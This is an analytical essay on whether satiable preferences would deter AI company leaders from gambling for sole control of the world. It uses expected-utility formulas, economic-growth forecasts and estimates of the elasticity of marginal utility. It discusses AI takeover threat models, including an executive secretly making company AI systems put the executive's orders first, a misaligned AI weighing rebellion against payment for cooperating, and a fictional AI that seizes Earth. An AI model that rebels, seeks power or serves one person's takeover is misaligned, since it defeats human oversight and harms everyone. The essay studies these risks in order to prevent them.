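# Satiable and insatiable preferences, and how much sole control of the future is worth

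## The choice between a share and sole control

The head of a leading artificial intelligence company may one day be able to choose between keeping a large, secure fortune, in an economy that AI has made many times bigger than today's, and trying to take control of everything. The attempt might succeed, or the person might lose the fortune, and perhaps liberty or life as well. The better option depends on what the person wants. Comfort, good health and time with family cost a limited amount, and the fortune would probably cover them. But no fortune would satisfy a wish to decide how everybody else lives.

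A preference is satiable if limited resources can satisfy it fully or almost fully, so that more resources add almost nothing. It is insatiable if more resources always add something that matters. The distinction matters for AI governance because it affects who would have a reason to gamble for total power.

A guaranteed share is the part of a much larger AI economy that a person would receive without seizing power. The guarantee is an assumption, and whether anyone could fulfil it is a separate problem. Sole control means that one person or small group decides how all resources are used, and nobody can overrule them. That is far more than great wealth, and more than ruling a country. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country today earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%.

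Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by a person's own standards, and marginal value is how much one more unit of something adds to that number. For most people, the marginal value of money falls as they grow richer, which economists call diminishing returns. A preference with diminishing returns can still be insatiable, because each extra dollar can add less than the one before while the total grows without limit. The usual way to compare gambles is by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

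Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) write in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so anyone who prefers the certain option values power over nine more lives at less than nine times power over their own. The example concerns typical individuals, and the people who end up running the world's most powerful companies may not be typical in this respect.

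### The argument

The case for thinking that a person in this position should leave sole control alone has four premises.

1. AI enlarges the economy so much that even a modest share of it could meet any satiable goal.
2. The person can rely on receiving the share.
3. The person's goals are satiable, and a share can meet them.
4. A failed attempt at sole control would cost the person most of what the share would have given.

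Sole control would therefore add too little to justify the risk. The person's goals are already almost fully met, so success would bring only a small gain, while failure would take away nearly everything. An attempt would make sense only above a break-even probability of success, which for this person is very high.

The argument is about what is prudent given the person's goals, not whether seizing control would be wrong, which is one reason it interests people who worry about leaders with few scruples. It also allows for exceptions: the third premise has two halves because some goals need few resources but cannot be met by any share. For example, a desire to be the one person in charge would be completely satisfied by one success, but no share of a larger economy can provide that.

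### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing whether rival AI projects could collaborate instead of racing. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of that part of the book, rivals may find it easier than they expect to agree on an equitable division of the gains, because human beings have diminishing returns to resources. The summary adds that returns may diminish less in future if resources can buy more time, whereas today they buy entertainments that the owner has no time for.

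Two years later Bostrom, with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, described "resource-satiable" values, which a small part of a very large economy could satisfy. They asked what powerful actors should give away. A poor state that spends 0.1% of its output on foreign aid changes little, but a sufficiently rich state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for that 0.1%. Whether it gives 0.1% or 10% may then matter less than whether it gives anything at all. They called the disposition to give at least such a small share "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. The argument about sole control applies the same fact to recipients. If a tiny fraction of the economy is enough for an excellent life, a person who expects to receive that fraction has less reason to fight for the whole.

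Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, names the leaders of frontier AI projects, alongside heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to attempt a takeover with AI's help. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI that could replace those people would weaken this check, and company leaders would be among the first to have it. The report also observes that powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards as long as none of them knows who would come out on top. 80,000 Hours likewise points out that most powerful people would stand to lose to a rival. A leader who is confident of being ahead has less reason to support safeguards, but satiable goals could still restrain such a leader if success were somewhat less than certain.

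### How large the economy would have to be

To quantify the first premise, Bostrom and his co-authors imagined an economy in which 5% of output would pay every human being $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. For the 7.6 billion people then alive, the payments come to about $304 trillion a year, so total output would be about $6,100 trillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. The economy would therefore have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings.

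On the same figures, whoever had sole control of that economy would command about 150 billion times the resources of a person living on the $40,000. Most of those extra resources would be worthless to someone whose preferences are satiable, but all of them would count for someone who thinks twice the resources are twice as good.

Over the past century, world output per person has doubled about every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. Bostrom and colleagues also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month after the arrival of human-level machine intelligence. The first premise matters to people now alive only if output doubles much faster than it has over the past century.

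### Whether AI will bring growth on that scale

The case for very fast growth rests on machines replacing labour. A firm that doubles its machines without hiring more workers gets less and less from each extra machine. That limit disappears if machines can do all the work, including building more machines. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up the change, although it might not cause it by itself.

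Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derived a condition under which growth keeps accelerating. (Tom Davidson also co-wrote the report on coups.) Their model has two feedback loops: progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh the slowdown from new ideas becoming harder to find. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite. No real economy can reach infinite output, so the date is best taken as a sign of how strong the loops could be.

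The main sceptical reply comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They treat production as a chain of tasks that all have to happen, so that the scarcest task limits the whole. A hospital with unlimited diagnostic software still needs someone to help a confused patient through the night. How tightly the weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and that nothing else changes. Output then rises by the factor

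(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, the same advance would multiply output by about 3.4. Both are far short of a 50-fold gain. To reach that this way, AI would have to take over tasks worth about 73% of the economy if σ is 0.75, 98% if it is 0.5, and more than 99.9% if it is 0.3. The formula somewhat understates the gain, because workers and capital would move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. Still, it explains how AI could be astonishingly good at many things while the economy became only moderately larger.

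Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time, letting automation speed up the discovery of new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. These results depend on an estimate of how many tasks firms have automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti got by querying ChatGPT and call a "heroic measurement". Halving that estimate lowers their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people in private business from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The slow path is therefore no more reliable a forecast than the six-year singularity.

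The two camps agree on more than their headline results suggest. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist but find that these do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion once the last weak links are gone. They disagree about how soon that happens and whether a few indispensable human tasks remain.

Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, who come from opposite sides of this dispute, have since worked on a common model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three paths for the United States up to 2030. By then, AI has raised output by 1.6% in the modest case, 8.3% in the substantial case and 32% in the extreme case, where growth reaches 15% a year. The paper gives no probabilities for them. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics and some of the feedback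 from automated research, so growth could be faster than in the extreme case. The paper comes from the research institute of Anthropic, an AI company whose leaders are among the people under discussion.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, regard economic growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years as extremely unlikely, even though they believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, against about 2% now. They argue that double-digit growth requires automation to spread quickly across the whole economy, people to keep spending heavily on what machines make, and firms to find buyers for the extra output. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, but they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

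The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, supports the same conclusion. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress. Even in a rapid scenario, they expected annual growth of only around 4%.

The table below shows how long the economy would take to grow 50- to 75-fold at each of these rates. Most of the rates are for the United States, while Bostrom's target is for the world, so the last column is a rough guide.

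| Growth per year | Source of the rate | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Roughly the present American rate | 198–218 |
| 2.5% | Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern, rate reached by 2075 | 158–175 |
| 4.5% | Middle of the baseline in Moll and Imas | 89–98 |
| 15% | Korinek and colleagues, extreme case | 28–31 |
| 100% | Yearly doubling, which Bostrom and colleagues cite from Hanson | About 6 |

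As of December 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. The wider economy has changed little. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that data-centre construction and the related stock-market gains have together raised American output by about 0.6%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds only small effects on productivity so far. Both results are consistent with either a world of weak links or the early years of an explosion.

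For humanity as a whole, then, the first premise is plausible over a century and uncertain over a few decades. It is easier to satisfy for the head of an AI company, who can already buy nearly every ordinary comfort. If a $10 billion fortune kept pace with Bostrom's 50- to 75-fold economy, it would become $500 billion to $750 billion, and the increase would hardly change the owner's daily life. The fortune might even grow faster than the economy. In the extreme case in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the scenarios paper, the share of national income going to owners of capital rises from about 40% to 54.8% by 2030, while total labour income barely changes. Owners would get a share of the larger economy automatically, but workers might get one only if governments or companies chose to provide it.

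Today's billionaires lack only things that money can't yet buy, such as a treatment for ageing. Those things depend more on technology than on the size of the economy, and Moll and Imas expect technology to advance much faster than measured economic growth. Slow growth is therefore a weaker objection to the argument when the person choosing is already very rich.

A more serious difficulty is that AI could make sole control a realistic aim well before it creates the abundance that is meant to make sole control pointless. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links delay the large gains and may speed up the risks, since damage to a single link can do great harm. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, company executives become powerful enough to take over by 2035, when the American economy has only tripled. An executive who held back then would be giving up an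 immediate opportunity for a share of growth that had mostly not happened yet.

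## How satiable and insatiable preferences change the calculation

An executive who turns down a chance of sole control gives up enormous resources. How much of a sacrifice this is depends on how much those resources would raise the executive's utility. That increase depends on the shape of utility, which is how utility rises as a person's resources grow.

### Five shapes of utility

Some preferences are fully satisfied once a person has enough. Someone who wants a comfortable house, good doctors and no debts benefits from each extra dollar until the money covers all three, but doesn't benefit from having more.

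Other wants are never fully satisfied but have bounded utility, which approaches a ceiling as resources grow. Medical spending may work like this, since each extra million dollars buys a smaller improvement than the last and no amount can buy more than perfect health.

Logarithmic utility rises by the same amount every time resources double. An investor who measures success in doublings would be as pleased to go from $1 billion to $2 billion as from $1 million to $2 million. Logarithmic utility has diminishing returns, but it has no ceiling, because another doubling is always possible.

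Utility is linear in resources if twice the resources are exactly twice as good. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and can make the same number from each unit of resources.

With convex utility, each unit is worth more than the last. Mako Yass's essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (2024) includes a story about an AI whose utility doubles with every unit it acquires. The AI has taken apart the Earth and spread into space, and it owns everything except one townhouse, where the last human lives with a bomb that could destroy everything within reach. The AI's best plan for taking the house would work about once in 80 billion attempts. It attacks anyway, because even that chance of owning slightly more has a higher expected utility than keeping what it has. The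 attack fails, and the AI loses everything.

Suppose an agent that controls the whole world is offered a bet with a 50% chance of doubling what it has and a 50% chance of losing it all. An agent with linear utility is indifferent, since the expected outcome is the one world it already has. An agent with satiable preferences refuses, because a second world would add almost nothing and losing the first would leave it with nothing. An agent with convex utility accepts, because it would gain more from a second world than it would lose by giving up the first.

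A person can refuse this bet even if their preferences are insatiable. Suppose their utility is the square root of their resources. The bet then has an expected utility of about 0.71, compared with 1 for keeping the world, so they refuse. But they would accept if the prize were more than four worlds. Someone with logarithmic utility would never risk losing everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But if losing left them a thousandth of a world, they would flip the coin for any prize above 1,000 worlds. If a person's utility has a ceiling, and keeping the world already puts them more than halfway from the utility of losing to that ceiling, they refuse no matter how large the prize is.

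An agent that keeps accepting double-or-nothing bets soon loses everything. Its chance of surviving 20 bets is about one in a million, so commenters on Yass's essay expect powerful convex agents to be rare. One of them adds that an agent able to secure everything its rivals own would not need to keep betting. A single successful attempt at sole control could end the betting before the agent lost everything. Yass thinks human utility mostly has diminishing returns, although it may become linear at the extremes, where altruism becomes the main motive.

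### The break-even probability

Let W be the yearly output of the whole economy, s the fraction of it that the person would receive as a guaranteed share, and F the yearly income that a failed attempt would leave. Write u for the person's utility. An attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected utility of p × u(W) + (1 − p) × u(F), while accepting the share gives u(sW). The two options are equally good at the break-even probability

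p* = [u(sW) − u(F)] / [u(W) − u(F)].

The denominator is the difference in utility between failure and sole control, and the numerator is the difference between failure and the share. If a person values the share at nine tenths of the way from failure to sole control, only a chance of success above 90% would justify an attempt.

Suppose the economy produces $100,000 trillion a year (10^17 dollars), about 1,200 times world output in 2017. The person's share is one millionth, or $100 billion a year. A failed attempt leaves the person with $10,000 a year, a quarter of what each person would receive in the economy Bostrom and his co-authors imagined.

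Economists often use a family of utility functions in which a single number, η, sets the shape. For an income of c,

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1 − η),

and when η is exactly 1 the function becomes the logarithm of c. The number η is the elasticity of marginal utility. It measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. Doubling someone's income divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^η, so the value halves when η is 1 and falls to a quarter when η is 2. Utility has a ceiling only if η is greater than 1. When η is 2, for example, utility is −1/c, which climbs towards zero and never gets there.

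| Shape of utility | η | Break-even probability p* |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | −1 | 0.000000000001 |
| Linear | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Diminishing, no ceiling | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic, no ceiling | 1 | 0.54 |
| Bounded | 1.5 | 0.9997 |
| Bounded | 2 | 0.9999999 |
| Satisfied at a threshold between F and the share | none | 1 |

Given the same economy, share and penalty, someone with linear utility should attempt to take over if the chance of success is better than one in a million, while someone with η = 2 should attempt it only if the chance of failure is below one in ten million.

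### Why diminishing returns are not enough

When η is 0.5, returns diminish, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is still enough to justify an attempt. Logarithmic utility gives a result in the middle. It assigns the same value to every tenfold increase in wealth. There are seven such increases between $10,000 and $100 billion, and six more between $100 billion and the whole economy. A $100 billion share therefore provides seven of the 13 steps, or 54% of the value, so an attempt is justified only if its chance of success is above 54%. A leader with the world's best AI systems might well expect better odds than that.

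In the logarithmic case, p* rises very slowly as the economy grows. If the share remains one millionth, output would have to grow by a further factor of 10^47 before p* reached 0.9. If the share instead stays at $100 billion while the prize grows, p* falls towards zero. Thornley and MacAskill make the general point in an appendix to *Risk-Averse AIs* that when an agent's utility has no upper bound, some prize is always big enough to make rebellion worthwhile, however generous the payment for cooperating and however small the chance of success. With η at 2, by contrast, p* would not fall below 0.9999999 even if the prize were infinite.

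The argument against seizing sole control therefore requires both a ceiling and a share that brings the person close to it. A value of η above 1 does not guarantee that the share is close enough. With η at 1.1, an income of $100 billion covers only about 80% of the distance from $10,000 to the ceiling, and p* is 0.84. A modest share can also leave a person well short of the ceiling. With η at 2 and a share of $40,000 a year, p* is 0.75. Under this argument, billionaires have a stronger reason for restraint than people on a basic income, who are much less likely to have the chance to seize control.

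Thornley and MacAskill apply the same reasoning to AI systems that turn out to have goals their developers did not intend. Suppose such an AI believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. If its utility is linear in resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep its cooperation. Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to approximate a bounded function instead:

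u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α determines how quickly utility nears its ceiling of 1. With α at 0.01, the AI would prefer a guaranteed payment of about $70 to a 50% chance of everything. An offer of about $394 would be enough even if the AI thought people were only 51% likely to pay.

They concede that such preferences seem unwise to humans, and that the function is a bad model of human preferences, since an agent with it accepts the same bets whether it has $1 or $1 million. Still, they think diminishing returns plausibly explain much of why humans rarely try to take over the world. History is weak evidence for that explanation, because hardly anyone has had a realistic chance of succeeding.

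A person's choices over ordinary sums also reveal little about whether their utility has a ceiling. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the AI values $1,000 for certain about the same as a 50% chance of $2,001, so on bets of that size it behaves almost like a linear agent. Yet its utility still has a ceiling, and about $3.94 million would secure its cooperation at the same 50% and 51% odds. Conversely, someone who is careful with a pension may have no ceiling. Estimates of η have the same weakness because they come mostly from choices over ordinary incomes.

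### What a failed attempt costs

These results assume that failure leaves the person with $10,000 a year instead of $100 billion. The argument's fourth premise is that failure brings a large loss like this, and the results depend heavily on it.

*Risk-Averse AIs* opens with an AI that nobody pays. If it rebelled and failed, it would lose little, because obeying would not have gotten it what it wanted either. A rich person can also have little to lose by trying to seize control, because their fortune may survive a failed attempt. For example, a chief executive might quietly arrange for the company's AI systems to put the executive's orders above everyone else's, then drop the plan when colleagues become suspicious. The board might never find out, or it might settle for a resignation, and the executive could keep the fortune either way.

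The next table keeps the economy and the share the same and changes only what failure leaves.

| Yearly income after failure | p* with logarithmic utility | p* with η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.54 | 0.9999999 |
| $1 billion | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| $10 billion | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| $50 billion | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| $99 billion | 0.0007 | 0.01 |
| $100 billion | 0 | 0 |

When η is 2, the break-even probability p* is almost exactly the fraction of the share that failure takes away. A person who would lose half the share should try for sole control if success is more likely than not, even though their preferences are about as satiable as anyone's. This is because the remaining $50 billion a year is also very close to the ceiling, so losing the other half would hardly matter to them. If failure costs nothing, p* is zero, and any chance of success makes trying worthwhile for anyone who still wants more.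 Someone who would be fully satisfied with what failure leaves is indifferent, because neither success nor failure would change anything they care about.

A penalty deters a satiable person only if it is severe enough to bring them back to the range where resources matter to them. A fine of several billion dollars would not do this to someone with $100 billion a year, but prison or the loss of nearly their whole fortune would. The people the argument is supposed to restrain are also best able to protect themselves from such penalties, by hiring good lawyers or keeping assets abroad.

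### A small moral cost

So far the only reason to hold back has been the risk of loss. Most people would also feel some reluctance to seize power over everyone else, because they think it wrong or because they would lose the respect of people they care about. Let d be the utility that the person gives up simply by making the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The break-even probability becomes

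p* = [u(sW) − u(F) + d] / [u(W) − u(F)].

If d is larger than u(W) − u(sW), the extra utility from having sole control instead of the share, then p* is greater than 1 and the person would decline even a guaranteed victory.

With η at 2 and the original figures, a moral cost of one ten-millionth of the gap between F and W is enough. A person living on $10,000 a year would lose the same utility if their income fell by a tenth of a cent a year. With η at 1.5, the cost has to be about 0.03% of the gap. With logarithmic utility it has to be 46%, which is as bad for the person as having their income divided by a million. With linear utility it has to cancel nearly all the value of owning the world.

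The required cost does not depend on F, since it only has to outweigh what success would add. It can therefore deter someone from taking sole control even when the risk of loss does not, either because failure would be painless or because success is almost certain. The second case is important for advanced AI. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge in *Risk-Averse AIs* that payment would not restrain an AI powerful enough to be nearly sure of winning. The same holds for a person who commands such an AI. If that person's preferences are satiable, slight scruples would still be enough to deter them, but with no scruples at all they would take sole control as soon as it was safe.

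The term can also be negative. A leader might enjoy the struggle, or might see taking control as a duty because a rival would otherwise take it and behave worse. When failure is ruinous, a weak motive of this kind makes little difference. With η at 2, a sense of duty worth a tenth of the gap between F and W lowers p* only to 0.90. If failure would leave the leader no worse off, even the slightest such motive is enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

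### Drexler's argument about shared growth

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes a related argument about rival states and companies in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A "Paretotopian" outcome is one in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change that helps someone and harms nobody a "Pareto improvement".

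Drexler begins with two actors who divide a fixed quantity of resources, so one's gain is the other's loss. He then lets the total grow and measures the results with logarithmic utility. Suppose each actor starts with half. If the total grows by 50% and the division stays equal, each gains 0.41 units of utility (the natural logarithm of 1.5). Taking 90% instead of half is worth another 0.59, so the larger share matters more than the growth. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal division gives each actor a gain of 6.9, while moving from 50% to 90% is still worth 0.59. Most of either actor's potential gain then comes from growth, which a conflict could put at risk.

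Suppose that an actor would lose all of its growth if its grab for 90% failed. By the break-even formula, the grab is worthwhile with 50% growth if its chance of success is above 41%, but with thousandfold growth the chance has to be above 92%.

However, the growth does not reduce the gain from taking a larger share. Under logarithmic utility, moving from 50% to 90% adds 0.59 units of utility whether the economy stays at today's size or becomes a million times larger. Once the growth is secure, or if taking more would not endanger it, the incentive to take more is as strong as before. Drexler's argument also depends on the parties starting with large shares. For somebody with a millionth of the economy, sole control would add 13.8 units, twice as much as thousandfold growth. With logarithmic utility, the argument is therefore much more persuasive for two great powers than for one executive.

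Drexler concedes in a footnote that the logarithmic model does not match how people see such choices. In the model, a rise from $100,000 a year to $200,000 is worth as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but most people would be far more eager for the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the person's situation when they judge it. To people today, half of a vastly larger economy looks almost as wonderful as nine tenths of it.

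This concession could mean that people's utility flattens faster than a logarithm. If η is 2, the rise from $100,000 is worth 1,000 times as much as the rise from $100 million, and satiable preferences would support Drexler's conclusion more strongly than his own model does. But if the effect comes from the viewpoint, as he suggests, it may wear off. A person who has grown used to $100 million could want the next doubling as keenly as they once wanted the first. Drexler accordingly says that his argument concerns a single decision about a very large change, and that a series of small decisions would be different. If the effect does wear off, rivals would find it easier to agree on a division before the growth arrives than after it.

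Drexler lists further reasons for optimism, including satiable desires and the growing importance of information goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others. He also thinks high living standards for all could make large differences in wealth easier to accept. But he says the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

### How much risk growth would justify

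In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how high a risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for the growth that AI could bring. This is a larger gamble, but it depends on the same parameter, η, which Jones calls γ.

In his basic model, society can run a powerful AI for as long as it chooses. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk that everyone dies. Society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, ten being the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is valued at about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is already worth about six times a year's consumption.

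With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises slowly as people get richer. Consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten, which takes 40 years and means accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η at 2, the ratio reaches ten after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. With η at 3, the accumulated risk is 2%. If the AI's risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should not use it at all in any of these cases.

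A richer version of the model has a single, immediate risk of extinction and compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The next table gives the highest risk that Jones finds worth accepting. In the singularity columns, consumption becomes infinite immediately.

| η | 10% growth | Singularity | Singularity, and yearly mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
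| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

If η is 1 or less, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics concentrates on values above 1. That is a fair reason for a government to reject such a utility function, but a leader might still have one.

Jones gives death a utility of zero and sets the maximum utility to match what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. With η at 2, the average American already has six sevenths of that maximum. Infinite consumption could add only the remaining seventh, so it would justify a risk of at most about 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver about half of that gain anyway, once future years are discounted, so the acceptable risk falls to one in 14, which is the 7.1% figure.

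On the same curve, a person with $100 billion a year is so near the ceiling that even infinite consumption would justify only about a one-in-17-million risk of death. Jones makes the general point that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher consumption. With logarithmic utility, wealth reduces that willingness far less. If failure meant death, the person with a $100 billion share would have a break-even probability of 0.60, not much higher than the 0.54 that applies when failure leaves $10,000 a year.

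Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, repeated the exercise with annual growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%. They put the highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction at 45% for logarithmic utility, 0.28% when η is 1.5 and about 0.001% when η is 2. When η is 0.7, they too find any risk short of certainty acceptable.

With η at 2, Growiec and Prettner's figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's, mainly because they place present living standards much closer to the ceiling. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing to them. On that assumption, the average person has almost nothing left to gain from growth. Jones's version is the better guide because he ties it to evidence about how people value their lives. The gap between the two papers also shows that η alone does not settle the question.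 Growiec and Prettner caution that this kind of model uses one number both for how people spread consumption over time and for how much existential risk they would accept, and nobody knows whether the two are linked.

Both papers calculate what a decision-maker acting for everyone should accept. Someone who tries to seize sole control may ignore other people's losses entirely. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision to deploy such AI will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who may be exceptionally low in risk aversion.

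The last column of Jones's table is the exception to the rule that a ceiling makes people cautious. In that column, AI also halves the yearly risk of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 7.1% to 30% when η is 2, and from 2.6% to 27% when η is 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and Jones describes them as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A very rich person with satiable tastes could therefore have a reason to gamble for extra decades of life, even if they wouldn't gamble for any sum of money. This reason applies only if sole control would provide those decades and the guaranteed share couldn't buy them.

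## Comfort, health and long life

People want many things just for themselves and their families: a good home, good doctors, interesting things to do, and a long, healthy life. A guaranteed share of a vastly larger economy would do much to provide these. How much more a person could gain from sole control depends largely on η, the elasticity of marginal utility. Many estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, the range in which the break-even probability is most sensitive to η.

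### Measuring η

One way to estimate η is to ask people how happy they are and compare the answers with their incomes. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, did this with about 212,000 answers from people aged 30 to 55, taken from six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. After adjusting for age, sex, education, marriage and work, they estimated the value of η that best fitted the relationship between income and reported happiness. The six surveys gave values between 1.19 and 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. The German and British surveys had questioned the same people year after year, and comparing each person's answers over time gave similar results.

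An η above 1 implies a ceiling, but people may approach it slowly. At an η of 1.26, a person's income has to grow about 14-fold to halve the remaining distance to the ceiling. At 1.5 it has to grow fourfold, and at 2 it has to double.

A happiness scale that stops at 10 might create a false ceiling, because someone who answers 10 cannot report feeling any better. Layard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged how long noises lasted. Those limited to a scale from 1 to 7 understated the differences between long noises, while those who could use any number gave answers roughly proportional to the true lengths. The happiness data showed some signs of the same compression, but correcting for it lowered the estimate only to 1.24.

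Tax schedules provide another estimate, on the assumption that governments set income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. If m is the tax rate on a person's last pound of income and a is the average rate on all of it, then

η = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − a).

For someone who pays 20% tax overall and 30% on the last pound earned, η is 1.6. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, applied the formula to British earnings of up to £1.94 million and got 1.52. They also estimated η from how households save (1.58), how much insurance they buy (2.19) and how they spend on food (3.57, with a very wide margin of error). They pooled all of these with Layard's British figure and got 1.53, with a confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61.

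The tax method cannot show how quickly extra money loses value for the very rich. They pay the top rate on nearly all their income, so their average rate is close to their marginal rate, and the formula gives an η near 1 whatever their preferences are. Groom and Maddison's estimate did fall, from 1.52 to 1.27, when they gave high earners more influence by counting every earnings bracket equally instead of weighting it by its number of taxpayers.

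These methods also may not all measure the same thing. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that they all depend on strong assumptions. In particular, a person's choices between gambles show which gambles they prefer, but not how much better off an extra dollar would make them. Someone might avoid risk because money soon stops improving their life, or because they dislike risk itself.

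Hammitt is concerned with public policy, where the aim is to measure well-being. An attempt at sole control is a gamble, so the relevant fact here is which gambles people prefer, whatever the cause. The happiness estimates are therefore less useful here than their consistency suggests, because they apply only if people choose the gamble with the highest expected happiness.

Estimates from risky choices are more relevant, but they vary enormously. Layard and colleagues cite one study in which game show contestants behaved almost as if η were zero, and another in which η was above 10 for insurance buyers. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, a study based on hypothetical choices, also found that η depends on the kind of choice, with medians ranging from 0.6 to 13.2. Utility curved more sharply in choices about risk than in choices about when to consume. People also differed widely within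 each kind of choice, so an average η is a poor guide to any one executive.

### Income and happiness

Psychologists have argued for years about whether happiness stops rising at high incomes. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that it levelled off between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. They asked yes-or-no questions about how people had felt the day before. Matthew Killingsworth instead collected over a million reports from Americans about how they felt at that moment. In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), he found that happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

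The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) concluded that happiness levels off only among the least happy 20% of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, happiness in this group stops rising at an income of about $100,000. In the middle of the happiness range it keeps rising steadily with log income, and in the happiest group it rises faster above $100,000 than below.

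A straight line against log income corresponds to an η of 1, so most of these people show no sign of a ceiling. The least happy group does show one, perhaps because more money would not remove the causes of its unhappiness. The acceleration in the happiest group means that the happiest rich people are further ahead of the happiest middle-income people than the straight line would predict. It does not show that any one person would enjoy each doubling of income more than the last.

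The textbook *Wellbeing* also treats well-being as logarithmic in income. It compares money to light and sound, where the change people perceive depends on the percentage change in the stimulus. The difference between an η of 1 and one of 1.26 is modest for most policy questions, but it could determine whether someone attempts to take sole control.

The next table uses the earlier example, with an economy of $100,000 trillion a year and a share of $100 billion. It gives the break-even probability for a ruinous failure and a milder one.

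| Evidence | η | p* if failure leaves $10,000 a year | p* if failure leaves $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killingsworth and colleagues, overall pattern | 1 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Layard and colleagues, low end of the interval | 1.16 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Layard and colleagues, combined estimate | 1.26 | 0.985 | 0.46 |
| Groom and Maddison, pooled estimate | 1.53 | 0.9998 | 0.70 |
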